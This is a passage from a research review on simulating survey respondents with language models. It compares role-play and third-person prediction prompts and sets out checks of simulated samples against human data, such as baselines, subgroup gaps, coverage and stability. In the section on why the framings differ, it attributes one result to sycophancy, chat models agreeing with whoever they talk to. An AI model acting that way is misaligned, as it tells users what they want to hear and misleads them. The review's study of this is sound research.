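The criterion moved by about 1.7 standard deviations, from very willing to very reluctant to judge a reply successful, while discrimination was poor in both framings. The fall in d′ from 0.31 to 0.23 is small enough that it might be chance. A judge with a d′ of 0.31 would pick the successful reply from a pair of one successful and one unsuccessful reply about 59% of the time, and a judge with a d′ of 0.23 would do so about 56% of the time. If they judged replies one at a time, even the best possible cut-off would give only 56% and 55% correct judgements.

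The same calculation shows that the models differed in how readily they said yes but had similar discrimination. In role-play, GLM-4.7 had the strongest bias against saying yes, with misses of 30.9% and false alarms of 13.4%. MiniMax-M2.5 was evenly balanced, with 21.7% and 21.8%. Their criteria were +0.46 and about 0, compared with Gemini's −0.84, but discrimination was between 0.31 and 0.33 for all three. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, was still wrong in 41.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.178. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with people, and the kappas between models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55.

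Gemini's two sets of verdicts agreed on 41% of the replies, about the highest agreement possible when one set was 80% yes and the other 20%. Nearly every reply that convinced the model as an observer must therefore also have convinced it as the poster. This also supports the idea that Gemini moved its cut-off and kept roughly the same ranking of the replies.

Chen and colleagues argue that across all eight models the change was more than a shifted cut-off. When the models switched from role-play to observing, the success rate of replies that used logical argument fell by 23.5 to 26.0 percentage points, compared with 13.9 to 19.7 points for replies that relied only on emotion or credibility. This difference appeared even between types of reply that had been equally successful in role-play. But the evidence is weak, because replies without logical argument made up less than 3% of the sample.

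The analysis of the texts gives somewhat better evidence that the framing also affects what a model responds to. In role-play, a long original post made the models much less likely to accept a reply, whereas it made only a small difference for people. This gap shrank considerably when the models were observers, and the effects of most other text features also moved closer to those in people. The effects of the reply's length and of the number of words such as "I" and "my" in the original post moved further away.

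The balanced sample makes the observers look worse than they might be in practice. Neither prompt told the model that half of the replies had succeeded, and on a real forum most replies probably fail. If only 5% of replies changed the poster's view and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, Gemini would misjudge 72% of replies as the poster and 20% as an observer. Always answering no would misjudge only 5%. The observer would then seem far better than the poster, though it would be no better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

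The forum's records are also imperfect, because a poster who changed their mind later in the discussion still counts as unpersuaded by the first reply. The models had no information about the posters beyond what they wrote in the post, so the highest accuracy they could reach is probably low.

### Answering as someone from a country

The most direct comparison for opinions uses the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, work and politics in many countries. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 of the survey's questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic for Egypt and Spanish for Mexico. The role-play prompt was "Answer as if you are from Egypt", and the third-person prompt was "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" Another version gave only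 the user's country ("I am from Egypt").

The researchers measured whether each prompt moved the model's answer towards the answers of real people in the country. They started from the model's default, its answer to the English question with no country mentioned:

alignment gain = distance from the default answer to people's answers − distance from the new answer to people's answers

Distances run from 0 to 1. If 60% of a country's people say yes to a question and 40% say no, an answer of "no" is 0.6 away from this distribution and an answer of "yes" is 0.4 away. A prompt that changes the model's answer from no to yes therefore gains 0.2. The table gives the average gain, and its last column gives the share of questions the model answered without hedging or refusing.

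| Model | User's country | Role-play | Third person | Answered: role-play, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 96.9%, 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 92.7%, 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 86.1%, 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 96.6%, 96.3% |

Third-person prediction more than doubled GPT-5.4's gain but added nothing for Claude. In the results for separate countries, prediction beat role-play in all 13 combinations for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in seven for Claude, about the number expected by chance. The improvements were modest in absolute terms, with GPT-5.4's remaining distance from people's answers falling from 0.313 to 0.270.

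Gemini's result is harder to interpret because the model refused more often when asked for a prediction, especially in Arabic. Its two averages therefore cover somewhat different sets of questions, which may explain some of the difference between them.

Three smaller models built for particular languages scored no higher with third-person prediction than with role-play. On the Arabic questions, Jais fell from 0.004 in role-play to −0.022 in third-person prediction, moving away from people's answers. YandexGPT fell from 0.020 to 0.010 on the Russian questions, and Airavata scored 0.031 both ways on the Hindi ones.

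The gains were largest where a country differs strongly and visibly from the model's default. All four models did well on religion, and most did well on Jordan, Egypt, India and China. On Great Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4's predictions gained only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen's were slightly worse than its default. Questions about trust in institutions were also hard. The models seem to have learned broad differences between countries, such as how religious they are, and prediction uses this information better than role-play does. Finer differences remain a problem in both framings.

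Every prompt ended by telling an unsure model to choose the option that "best matches your view", even when the task was to predict somebody else's view. This instruction probably hides part of the effect, and a third-person prompt without it might have widened the gap.

Wedgwood and colleagues took one answer from each model per question and prompt, and compared it with the answers of a whole population. On an ordered scale, the single answer closest to a population's answers overall is the median. The study therefore measures how closely a model's answer matches a country's typical answer under each framing. It doesn't test whether 100 role-played Egyptians would disagree with one another as 100 real Egyptians do, or whether the model can predict any particular Egyptian's answers.

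### Predicting one person's party

Evidence about particular people comes from a robustness check in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*. The task was to say which of nine parties a German survey participant felt closest to, given up to 100 other facts and answers from the same person. Three Qwen3 models tried it with three prompts:

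- The original prompt told the model to "fully immerse yourself in this persona".
- A shorter role-play prompt said "Answer as a real person with these traits".
- The prediction prompt asked for "the most likely response this individual would provide".

The table gives individual-level accuracy with the complete profile.

| Model | Immersive role-play | Short role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
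| Qwen3-8B | 28.8% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.9% | 33.7% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.3% | 39.7% | 42.8% |

The researchers repeated the test with less complete profiles, for 18 comparisons in all. Prediction beat the immersive prompt in 16 of them, by 2.5 percentage points on average, and the short prompt in all 18, by 2.3 points. No single comparison means much, because changing the temperature alone moved Qwen3-8B's accuracy with the complete profile from 28.8% to 32.5%, but the consistency across comparisons is more convincing.

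The prediction prompt also asked for the "most likely" response, which the role-play prompts did not. Choosing the most likely response raises accuracy, as the earlier arithmetic showed, so this wording may explain the gain as well as the change of perspective does. Wang and colleagues did not report how the three prompts affected the distribution of party choices, which asking for the most likely answer could distort. It would be useful to test a role-play prompt that asks the model for the answer it would be most likely to give.

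### A case where the framing hardly mattered

Framing doesn't always matter. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on choices between two gambling machines with stated prizes and probabilities. The researchers had human choices for 9,831 such problems and gave the models three versions of the task. One asked which machine "the person" chooses, another asked what percentage of people choose each machine, and the third asked "Which machine do you choose?"

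The researchers compared the answers with people's choices and with expected value, the average payout of a machine over many plays. A machine that pays $12 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of $6. A player who cares only about average winnings will prefer it to a certain $5, but many people take the $5. The table shows GPT-4o's results when prompted to think step by step.

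| Task | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Predict one person | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Estimate the shares | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Choose as a participant | 0.93 | 0.61 |

People's own choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. GPT-4o therefore treated people as far more rational than they are, whether it was predicting their choices or choosing as a participant. (For choosing as a participant, the paper gives GPT-4o's correlation as 0.90 in the introduction and 0.93 in the detailed results.) The other models were also too rational when they reasoned step by step, except Llama-3 8B, the smallest, whose correlation was only 0.20 when it estimated shares. Giving the decision-maker a demographic profile did not change the conclusion.

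The instruction to reason made a much bigger difference than the framing. Without it, GPT-4o's answers were noisier and less like people's, and their correlation with expected value was 0.28 when it predicted and 0.29 when it chose. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational than its predictions for humans and closer to human choices.

Estimating shares directly did have the advantage of allowing intermediate values such as 70%. With step-by-step reasoning, a prediction for one person came out the same every time, so the simulated share was always 0% or 100%. GPT-4o's mean squared error against the human shares was 0.13 for direct estimates and about 0.16 for the other two tasks, although the direct estimates correlated slightly less with people's choices.

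All three prompts stated that the player's goal was to maximise the dollars received. This may have pushed the models towards answers based on expected value in every framing and hidden a difference between the framings. Still, changing the perspective can't correct a wrong assumption about people that the model applies from both perspectives.

### Comparisons that change more than the perspective

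Some of the most striking differences between role-play and prediction come from studies that also changed the form of the answer. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) compared two ways of simulating a European survey. In the role-play procedure, the model answered three questions about loneliness as one adult from a stated country and age group, up to 150 times per group. In the direct procedure, it estimated the distribution of total scores, from 3 to 9, across the whole group.

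Younger adults were lonelier than older ones in all four countries. The table gives the average loneliness score of people aged 65 or over minus that of people aged 18 to 34, so the correct sign is negative. Each model's cells show the role-play result first and the direct estimate second.

| Country | People | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | +0.93, −0.08 | −0.23, −0.95 | −0.93, −0.37 |
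| Italy | −0.89 | +1.23, +0.05 | +0.65, −0.85 | −0.86, −0.31 |
| Poland | −1.10 | +1.37, −0.14 | +0.39, −0.59 | −0.63, −0.41 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | +0.03, −0.06 | −0.47, −0.69 | −0.74, −0.23 |

In role-play, Mistral's simulated older people were lonelier than its younger ones in every country, although the difference in Sweden was close to zero. Terra's role-play showed the same pattern in Italy and Poland. Most of the error came from the simulated older adults. Older Italians scored 4.19 on average, while Terra's role-played older Italians scored 5.98 and its direct estimate was 4.10. The overestimate in role-play looks like the stereotype of the lonely pensioner, though the study can't confirm the cause. Removing the age from Mistral's role-play prompt reduced the average error for the two age groups in all four countries.

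DeepSeek is the exception, because its role-play came closer to the actual age gap than its direct estimates did. But the role-play made both age groups too cheerful by similar amounts, so the errors cancelled when one average was subtracted from the other. DeepSeek's direct estimates of the two group averages were more accurate in every country. One wording of the role-play prompt produced too many unusable answers from the simulated older respondents, so the role-play figures are less certain.

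The direct procedure did better in most comparisons, but it changed the perspective, the form of the answer and the number of answers at once, so Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the difference to perspective. Asking for the score of "one adult aged 65 or older in Italy" in the third person, with the same three questions, would show how much of the improvement remains.

The study also shows how much wording can matter within one framing. The researchers used three role-play introductions with nearly the same meaning, which began with phrases such as "Answer the following survey as one adult" and "Take the perspective of one adult". Terra's age gap for Sweden ranged from −1.70 with one to +0.90 with another. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz and others, 2025) also found that simulations are affected by how a prompt assigns the role and introduces the demographics. If a study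 compares only one role-play prompt with one prediction prompt, a difference caused by wording can easily be mistaken for an effect of framing.

The conditions differ even more in *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2024), an early study that used GPT-4 Turbo on 15 published experiments. In "observer mode", the model read a summary of the design and chose among the real conclusion, its opposite and no relationship. In "participant mode", it role-played people in each experimental group, and the researchers checked whether the difference between the groups was in the right direction. Observer mode scored 66% and participant mode 47.9%.

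The percentages are not comparable because a random guess among three conclusions is right a third of the time, while a random direction is right about half of the time. Participant mode also left out any conclusion that its answers couldn't test, and the automatic conversion of each design into instructions for participants lost many details. On five newer papers, which the model was unlikely to have seen in training, the order reversed, with participant mode at 66.7% and observer mode at 60.2%. With only five papers, one paper can move the average by 20 points, so neither ranking is very reliable.

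### Predictions and role-played acts that disagree

If a model drew on the same beliefs about people in both framings, its predictions would match what it does in role-play. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested this with the trust game. A player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner decides how much to give back. The researchers asked three open models how a player's characteristics, such as age or education, would affect the amount sent. The same models then played the game as 50 personas.

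When the models were asked how many dollars each group would send, the median correlation between the predicted and role-played orders of the groups was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0 for Llama 3.1 8B. The predictions depended on the question. When Llama 70B was asked to rank age groups by how trusting they are, with no mention of the game, it gave the exact reverse of the order it later produced in role-play, but when it was asked about dollars, the two orders matched exactly.

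The models' predictions were also wrong about how much personality would affect their personas' behavior. The share of variation due to openness implied by their dollar estimates differed from the share in role-play by 0.54 to 0.56, out of a possible 1. Adding the model's own prediction to the role-play prompt made some models more consistent, but adding a different expectation chosen by the researcher tended to make them less consistent.

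Many of the characteristics had only a few levels, and a correlation of 1 or −1 between two short rankings can easily occur by chance. The study also had no human players, so Mannekote and colleagues can show that prediction and role-play disagree but not which is closer to people. A model's own prediction is therefore a poor substitute for comparing its role-play with human behavior.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), a Pennsylvania State University study of emotions, found a drawback of third-person framing that may not show up in accuracy scores. People and eight models rated everyday situations on 17 scales, such as pleasantness and the effort required. The prompt began "Imagine that you recently", described the situation, and then named the emotion, as in "you felt guilt". The models rated different situations involving the same emotion too much alike and distinguished too sharply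 between emotions.

When asked about another person's reaction, the models gave even less varied ratings for each emotion, and their ratings for different emotions moved even further apart. They also rated the same unpleasant situations as less unpleasant and less effortful for somebody else. People had rated only their own reactions, so some of that last difference may be reasonable. But the loss of variety matters to anyone who wants simulated people to disagree as real people do.

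### Why the framings differ

Chen, Chen and Li attribute their result to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with whoever they are talking to. In role-play, the user's message puts the argument directly to the model, so agreeing with the user means accepting the argument. When the model is an observer, the same argument is part of someone else's conversation. This explanation fits both the direction of the change in all eight models and an odd contrast with people, who tend to think persuasive messages influence others more than themselves.

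Expectations about how often people change their minds could produce the same result. A model may take the rarity of an event into account more when asked to forecast it than when asked whether it agrees with an argument. Two small prompt changes would help separate the explanations. If sycophancy is the cause, presenting the argument in role-play as something the poster read earlier should make the model accept it less often. If expectations are the cause, telling the observer model that half of the replies succeeded should make it predict success much more often.

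Sycophancy can't explain the World Values Survey results, because nobody in those prompts argued for an answer. The default described earlier is a better explanation. A model told to answer as an Egyptian still has to set aside its own usual answer, while a model questioned in the third person is predicting someone else's from the start. In all four large models, the answers moved further from the default in the third person than in role-play. Moving further was not always an improvement, since Claude's answers did so without getting closer to people's.

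Prediction may also score better than role-play because phrases like "the most likely response" and "how someone would answer" invite a typical answer, and typical answers do well on both accuracy and the distance used by Wedgwood and colleagues. If so, prediction should do worse on measures of variety, as it did with the emotion ratings. This explanation would account for much of the evidence here without assuming that the model understands people any better in the third person.

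Finally, asking for a prediction may make it easier for a model to recall published results. The World Values Survey and many of the 15 field experiments were public before the models' training ended. Asking how Jordanians would answer is close to asking what the survey found, more so than telling the model to be a Jordanian. Observer mode did score lower on newer papers, which fits this explanation, but the drop was only from 66% to 60.2%. Recall is not a problem for a researcher who wants a good estimate of a known population, but it is when the same method has to work on a new question.

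The gambling study shows a limit to all of these explanations. When a model reasons carefully from a wrong theory of how people decide, it makes the same error whether it is asked to role-play a person or predict that person's choice.

### Which framing to try first

Third-person prediction is the better first choice for predicting how a described person will answer a survey question. It did better in the German party test, though only by two or three points, and it is no harder to run. It is also better for finding the typical answer in a country, at least with large general-purpose models. Asking directly for percentages is better than either way of simulating individuals for estimating a group's full distribution of answers. Earlier comparisons found this, and the loneliness study mostly confirms it.

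Role-play is the better first choice when the model has to produce what a participant would, such as an objection to a product, a turn in a conversation or a series of decisions that depend on one another. It also suits piloting a questionnaire, where the aim is to find confusing questions and the exact wording matters. The researcher isn't relying on the simulated percentages in these uses.

Under either framing, the raw rate of yes answers is an unreliable guide to whether people will be persuaded, buy or agree. Gemini's 20% as an observer had no better basis than its 80% in role-play, though the lower figure may look more realistic. Within the limits described earlier, researchers can get around the shift in the model's threshold for answering yes by setting the cut-off from a reliable base rate, or by comparing people or messages in pairs with a Bradley–Terry model.

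A small test with human answers can partly show how framing affects a particular model. It should include two or three wordings of each framing, because a single wording can mislead, and it should count misses, false alarms and refusals separately. A few dozen answers are enough to notice a large difference in leaning, such as a model answering yes 80% of the time under one prompt and 20% under the other.

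A difference in accuracy takes many more answers to establish. If exactly one of the two prompts is right on 20% of the answers, the test needs about 1,300 independent answers before an advantage of 2.5 percentage points exceeds two standard errors. With fewer, it is sensible to keep the framing that suits the task and work on getting better information about the people, which made a bigger difference in the same German test. Providing a complete profile instead of none raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the prediction prompt from 27.3% to 37.8%.

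## Checking simulated people and groups against real ones

A fair check compares the simulation with human answers that were not used to build it or to choose its profile, prompt or cut-off. The researcher should also write down in advance what result would be good enough, because there are so many measures that almost any simulation does well on at least one.

Survey methodologists distinguish errors of representation, where the sample doesn't match the population, from errors of measurement, where the recorded answers are wrong. A simulated survey can have both, because invented profiles may not match the population and the model may give the wrong answer for a correct profile. Building the profiles from a representative sample of real participants largely removes errors of representation, so the checks below can focus on errors of measurement.

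The first check takes the least work. Few projects need all the checks, and a firm that wants only an overall percentage can skip those about individuals.

### Simple baselines

The majority baseline shows whether a simulation beats predicting the same answer for everyone. A baseline that is harder to beat uses the same profile the model receives. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, built one as a lookup table. To predict a person's answer, a program finds other people with the same demographics in the human data and takes their most common answer. If there are too few, it uses a broader group, such as everyone in the same country, and finally the whole sample. The program uses the answers of one half of the participants to predict those of the other half.

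The test compared four models with this table on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, with about 100 people per question. The American profiles included political views and party as well as demographics. Each model either gave a single answer or gave a probability for every option, in which case the most likely option counted as its prediction. The table below shows individual-level accuracy.

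| | US attitudes: single answer | US attitudes: probabilities | World values: single answer | World values: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | mostly unusable |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | about 59% | 38.8% | 39–40% |

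No model beat the lookup table. A logistic regression on the same profiles did better than the table on the American questions, scoring 62.2%. Sonnet's best result on those questions was a tie with the table, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.8 points behind to 2.2 points ahead. A check with about 1,000 answers therefore can't detect an advantage of one or two points.

On world values, Haiku matched less than half as many answers as the lookup table, but the two were much closer on other measures. Haiku's answers were on average 1.86 scale points from the person's own, compared with 1.74 for the table. When Haiku stated probabilities, it typically gave the person's real answer a 17% chance, compared with 18% for the table (these are geometric means, calculated from the study's log-loss scores). A firm could therefore use the model with little loss of accuracy if it needs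 only a rough position on a scale, but not if it needs exact answers.

A tie with the lookup table is a respectable result for a model, because the table requires many human answers to the question it predicts and the models had none. But anyone with enough human data to build the table could use it instead of a model. A model would be most useful on questions that nobody has asked people yet, and results from two widely published surveys are weak evidence of how well it would do on those.

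### The retest ceiling

When some participants have answered the questions twice, the simulation's accuracy has a place between the baseline and the test–retest ceiling:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The richest profiles in Park's study closed about two thirds of this gap, with an accuracy of 72.8% when people repeated 79.5% of their own answers. If people had repeated 95%, the same accuracy would have closed only 38% of the gap.

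The ceiling also shows which questions are not worth simulating for individuals. If the most common answer is right for 59% of people, and people repeat only 62% of their own answers, even an excellent simulation can do only slightly better than guessing that answer for everyone. Those questions may still be fine for estimating a group's percentages, because changes in individual answers partly cancel out.

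### Telling individuals apart

A simulation can be accurate without distinguishing one person from another, so it helps to also calculate the correlation between simulated and real answers across people within each question, then average the results. Pooling all the questions inflates the correlation. If nearly everyone rates one product 8 out of 10 and another 2, a simulation that predicts those two averages for every person will show a high pooled correlation while containing no information about individuals.

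Digital twins need the strongest evidence of accuracy, because buyers pay for the extra data on each person. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported on a study in which twins did not replicate the views of the people they were modeled on. The correlation of about 0.2 mentioned earlier comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a set of preregistered comparisons between people and their twins. At that correlation, differences between the twins account for about 4% (0.2²) of the variation among the people.

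The study's design is also worth copying. It compared the full profile with a summary, with demographics alone and with an empty profile, then repeated the comparison with other models and at another temperature. If the full profile does no better than the empty one, the data on each person are not helping.

A researcher can also run the simulation with the profiles shuffled, so that each participant gets somebody else's. The prompts stay as long and as varied as before, but the profiles no longer match the participants. If accuracy hardly falls, the profiles are adding realistic-looking variety but not information about the participants.

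### The distribution and its spread

Groups are easier to simulate than individuals. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng asked models for single answers to the American questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and human answers averaged 0.056 to 0.090, depending on the model. When they asked for probabilities and averaged them, it fell to between 0.011 and 0.023. On the world values questions, the divergence was 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers and about 0.04 to 0.05 for probabilities, leaving out the smallest model.

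The researchers describe the best American results as essentially the human distribution, which is too generous for many uses. Divergences look small because they grow roughly with the square of the error. Suppose that 60% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question:

| Simulated share of yes | Error | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 3 points | 0.0007 |
| 72% | 12 points | 0.012 |
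| 90% | 30 points | 0.09 |
| 100% | 40 points | 0.24 |

A divergence of 0.011 on a question like this is an error of nearly 12 percentage points. Researchers who use this measure should therefore also report the error in points.

The natural benchmark for a simulation is a second human sample. Two random samples of 500 people will typically differ by about three points on such a question, and a simulation doesn't need to be closer than that. An error of 12 points is too large to be due to sampling chance.

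The average error can also fail to show that simulated answers vary less than human ones. The researcher should compare the standard deviations of the simulated and human answers, and look at the share of respondents who give the most popular answer. According to Smith, nearly all of Pew's synthetic respondents gave the same answer to some questions. If 95% of simulated respondents agree on a subject that people normally argue about, the user should suspect a fault in the simulation before accepting that the consensus is real.

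### Differences between subgroups

An overall percentage can be nearly right even if the simulation is badly wrong about a minority. If a group makes up 12% of the sample, an error of 20 points in its answers moves the total by only 2.4 points. Pew's test of digital-twin surveys (Smith et al., 2026, *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*) found them poor at estimating public opinion overall and especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Accuracy tends to fall further for people with uncommon combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans.

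Researchers should check both each group's average answer and the gaps between groups. A standard measure of the gaps is eta squared (η²), the share of the variation in answers that group membership accounts for. It is 0 when all the groups have the same average, and 1 when the members of each group all give the same answer but answers differ between groups.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng found large exaggerations of this kind. Political views accounted for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% among simulated Americans. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% among real Americans and up to 67% among simulated ones. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

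These are the most extreme cases. The median excess on the American questions was between 0.03 and 0.10, and part of that may be noise, because the models' figures come from about 100 simulated people per question while the human figures come from the full survey. With 100 people in seven groups, chance alone gives an η² of about 0.06 (6 divided by 99). Chance could not produce 67%, however, and Suchecki and Florès measured over-determination in a much larger sample.

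The exaggeration would also affect marketing decisions, which often depend on which segment is keenest on something and by how much. In the study, the simulations made the gap between the highest and lowest segments two to four times too large. The wrong segment came out as the keenest in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. In up to 41% of international cases, the simulations showed a gap of at least 25 points where real segments differed by 10 points or less.

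Small samples probably make these results look somewhat worse too, since chance widens the gap between the highest and lowest of several small groups. Picking the wrong segment also matters little if the real segments are almost tied. The false gaps are more worrying, because a company might design a campaign around a difference that doesn't exist.

Simulations can also fail in the opposite direction. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, tested a simulation called THESEUS in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* The average error was 6.6 points overall, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the model pulled every group towards an even split. Such errors can cancel in the overall figure. For example, if 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a measure, and the simulation shows 76%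 and 32%, it is wrong by 14 and 12 points. With equal numbers in each party, the total is 54% instead of 55%.

Whether a model exaggerates or understates the differences between groups may depend on the question. It has more room to exaggerate when groups barely differ, as with confidence in banks, and to understate when parties are far apart. The systems also differ in how they build simulated respondents and turn probabilities into answers. Because some simulations already understate the gaps between groups, a correction that always shrinks those gaps would make them worse.

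The size of the human sample limits how well researchers can check whether a model exaggerates differences between groups. With 100 people in each of two groups, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so researchers can detect only very large exaggerations. Simulating more respondents doesn't reduce this error, so they have to collect more human answers or use broader groups.

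### How answers fit together

A simulation can match the percentage of people who give each answer to every question and still contain nobody who resembles a real person. Suppose half of a company's staff like both their job and their manager, and the other half like neither. A simulation in which half like only their job and half like only their manager would get both percentages right, but no simulated employee would share both opinions with a real one.

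To check whether simulated answers are related to one another as human answers are, researchers usually compare the correlations between questions in the two samples. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, found that an overall score for these correlations can completely fail to detect missing relationships. A program that drew each answer independently scored about as well as one half of the human sample did against the other. This is probably because most pairs of questions in a long survey are only weakly related among people too, so a simulation with no relationships gets most pairs nearly right. It is better to check the pairs that are most strongly related among people.

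Kumagae and Kaneko propose comparing whole respondents instead, in four steps:

1. Treat each respondent as a complete list of answers. The distance between two respondents is their average difference per question.
2. For every real person, find the nearest simulated respondent, and take the distance within which 95% of the real people have one.
3. Do the same among the real people, using each person's nearest fellow participant.
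4. Divide the first distance by the second.

If 95% of people are within 0.30 of a simulated respondent and within 0.25 of another real person, the respondent coverage gap is 0.30/0.25, or 1.2. A gap of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would.

A second ratio, the off-support ratio, measures how far simulated respondents are from the nearest real person, again relative to the distances among real people. It is above 1 when the simulation contains combinations of answers that real people don't give. When it is below 1 and the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated respondents cluster around typical people and miss the others.

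The researchers tested six models on 100 questions from the World Values Survey (2,594 American participants) and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies (5,453 participants). They divided the participants into overlapping groups, such as women in their thirties, by up to eight attributes and generated 100 respondents for each group. The models answered one question at a time, with access to up to three of the respondent's earlier answers.

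The last two rows of the table are for statistical programs fitted to each group's human answers. One draws each answer independently, in the same proportions as the group's answers. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how answers to pairs of questions are related.

| Generator | Values: coverage gap | Values: off-support ratio | Election: coverage gap | Election: off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
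| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |

Every language model covered the real people less well than independent draws did. Llama's simulated respondents clustered around typical people, while Qwen's simulated election respondents included combinations that real voters don't have.

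The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage, because the statistical programs learned from the same people they were scored on. Kumagae and Kaneko treat these programs as reference points rather than competitors. The language models also saw only three earlier answers, which is very little for keeping a simulated person consistent over 100 questions. Showing the whole history, allowing more reasoning or using the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made some models score close to independent draws or slightly better, but none of these settings beat the copula.

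A further test adjusted the models' answers so that the percentages on each question matched the human ones. The coverage gap on the values survey fell to between 1.13 and 1.15, just below the 1.16 of independent draws, so the models had done worse than independent draws because their percentages were wrong. With the percentages corrected, the links between the models' answers improved coverage only slightly over having no links.

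The coverage gap uses the 95th percentile, so it depends mostly on people with unusual combinations of answers. A company interested only in its typical customers can accept a high coverage gap, but anyone who wants to divide customers into segments or study which attitudes go together should not.

### Stability across prompts, models and repeat runs

Researchers should repeat the whole simulation before trusting its results, but a stable result can still be wrong. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested both stability and accuracy. They ran one survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They generated 21 simulated data sets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three human samples, for a total of 11,648 observations and 123 variables.

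The method of generating respondents greatly affected how stable the results were. When a single prompt produced a batch of respondents, the results passed the checks for consistency between waves at an average rate of 0.59. Generating respondents one after another raised the rate to 0.75. A two-stage method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 0.86, close to the human samples' 0.87.

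Agreement with people averaged below 0.50 in nearly all of the simulated conditions, including those that were very consistent from week to week. A model with a fixed bias will reproduce that bias every time, so a vendor's claim that its panel gives repeatable results is little evidence of accuracy. Stability also varied with the measure. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly reproducible, but product perceptions, scales made up of several questions and relationships between variables were much less so.

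Increasing the number of simulated respondents doesn't remove bias either. When Verasight went from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With the same increase, random sampling error on an evenly split question would fall from about 2.2 points to 0.7. A margin of error calculated from the number of simulated respondents covers only this random error, so it understates the total error.

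Listing the same facts about each person in a different order in the prompt can change an overall result by ten points or more, even when the question wording stays the same. The researcher should run the simulation with several orders of the facts and of the answer options, two or three wordings of the prompt, and at least one other model, and report the range of results. If the range is 12 points, the simulation can't support a conclusion that depends on a five-point difference.

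Researchers should report failed answers too. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng asked the smallest Llama model for probabilities on questions about world values, 85% of its replies were unusable. An accuracy score based on the remaining 15% would describe a different, probably easier, set of answers than the full set.

### Questions newer than the training data

Language models train on published polls, so they may do well on familiar questions by remembering the results. Researchers can check for this by testing a model on questions that were first asked after its training data ended. Web search has to be off during the test, or the model could look up the results.

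Most of the available figures come from Verasight. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, and within 1.8 on which party people wanted to vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was wrong by up to 12.8 points. Adding live news didn't help. *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, also for Verasight, compared simulations with 1,500 adults. The simulations similarly approximated results on the most common poll questions but failed on most new ones. Switching to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning, and adding voter turnout and one political attitude to the profile, did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-5 is now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

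Comparing popular questions with new ones can't show whether a model does worse on the new ones because they are obscure or because they are new, since they are usually both. A better test would have three sets: old and popular, old and obscure, and new. If accuracy is lower on the second set than on the first, the model depends on having seen many polls on a subject. If it is lower still on the new questions, that would suggest that the model's knowledge is out of date.

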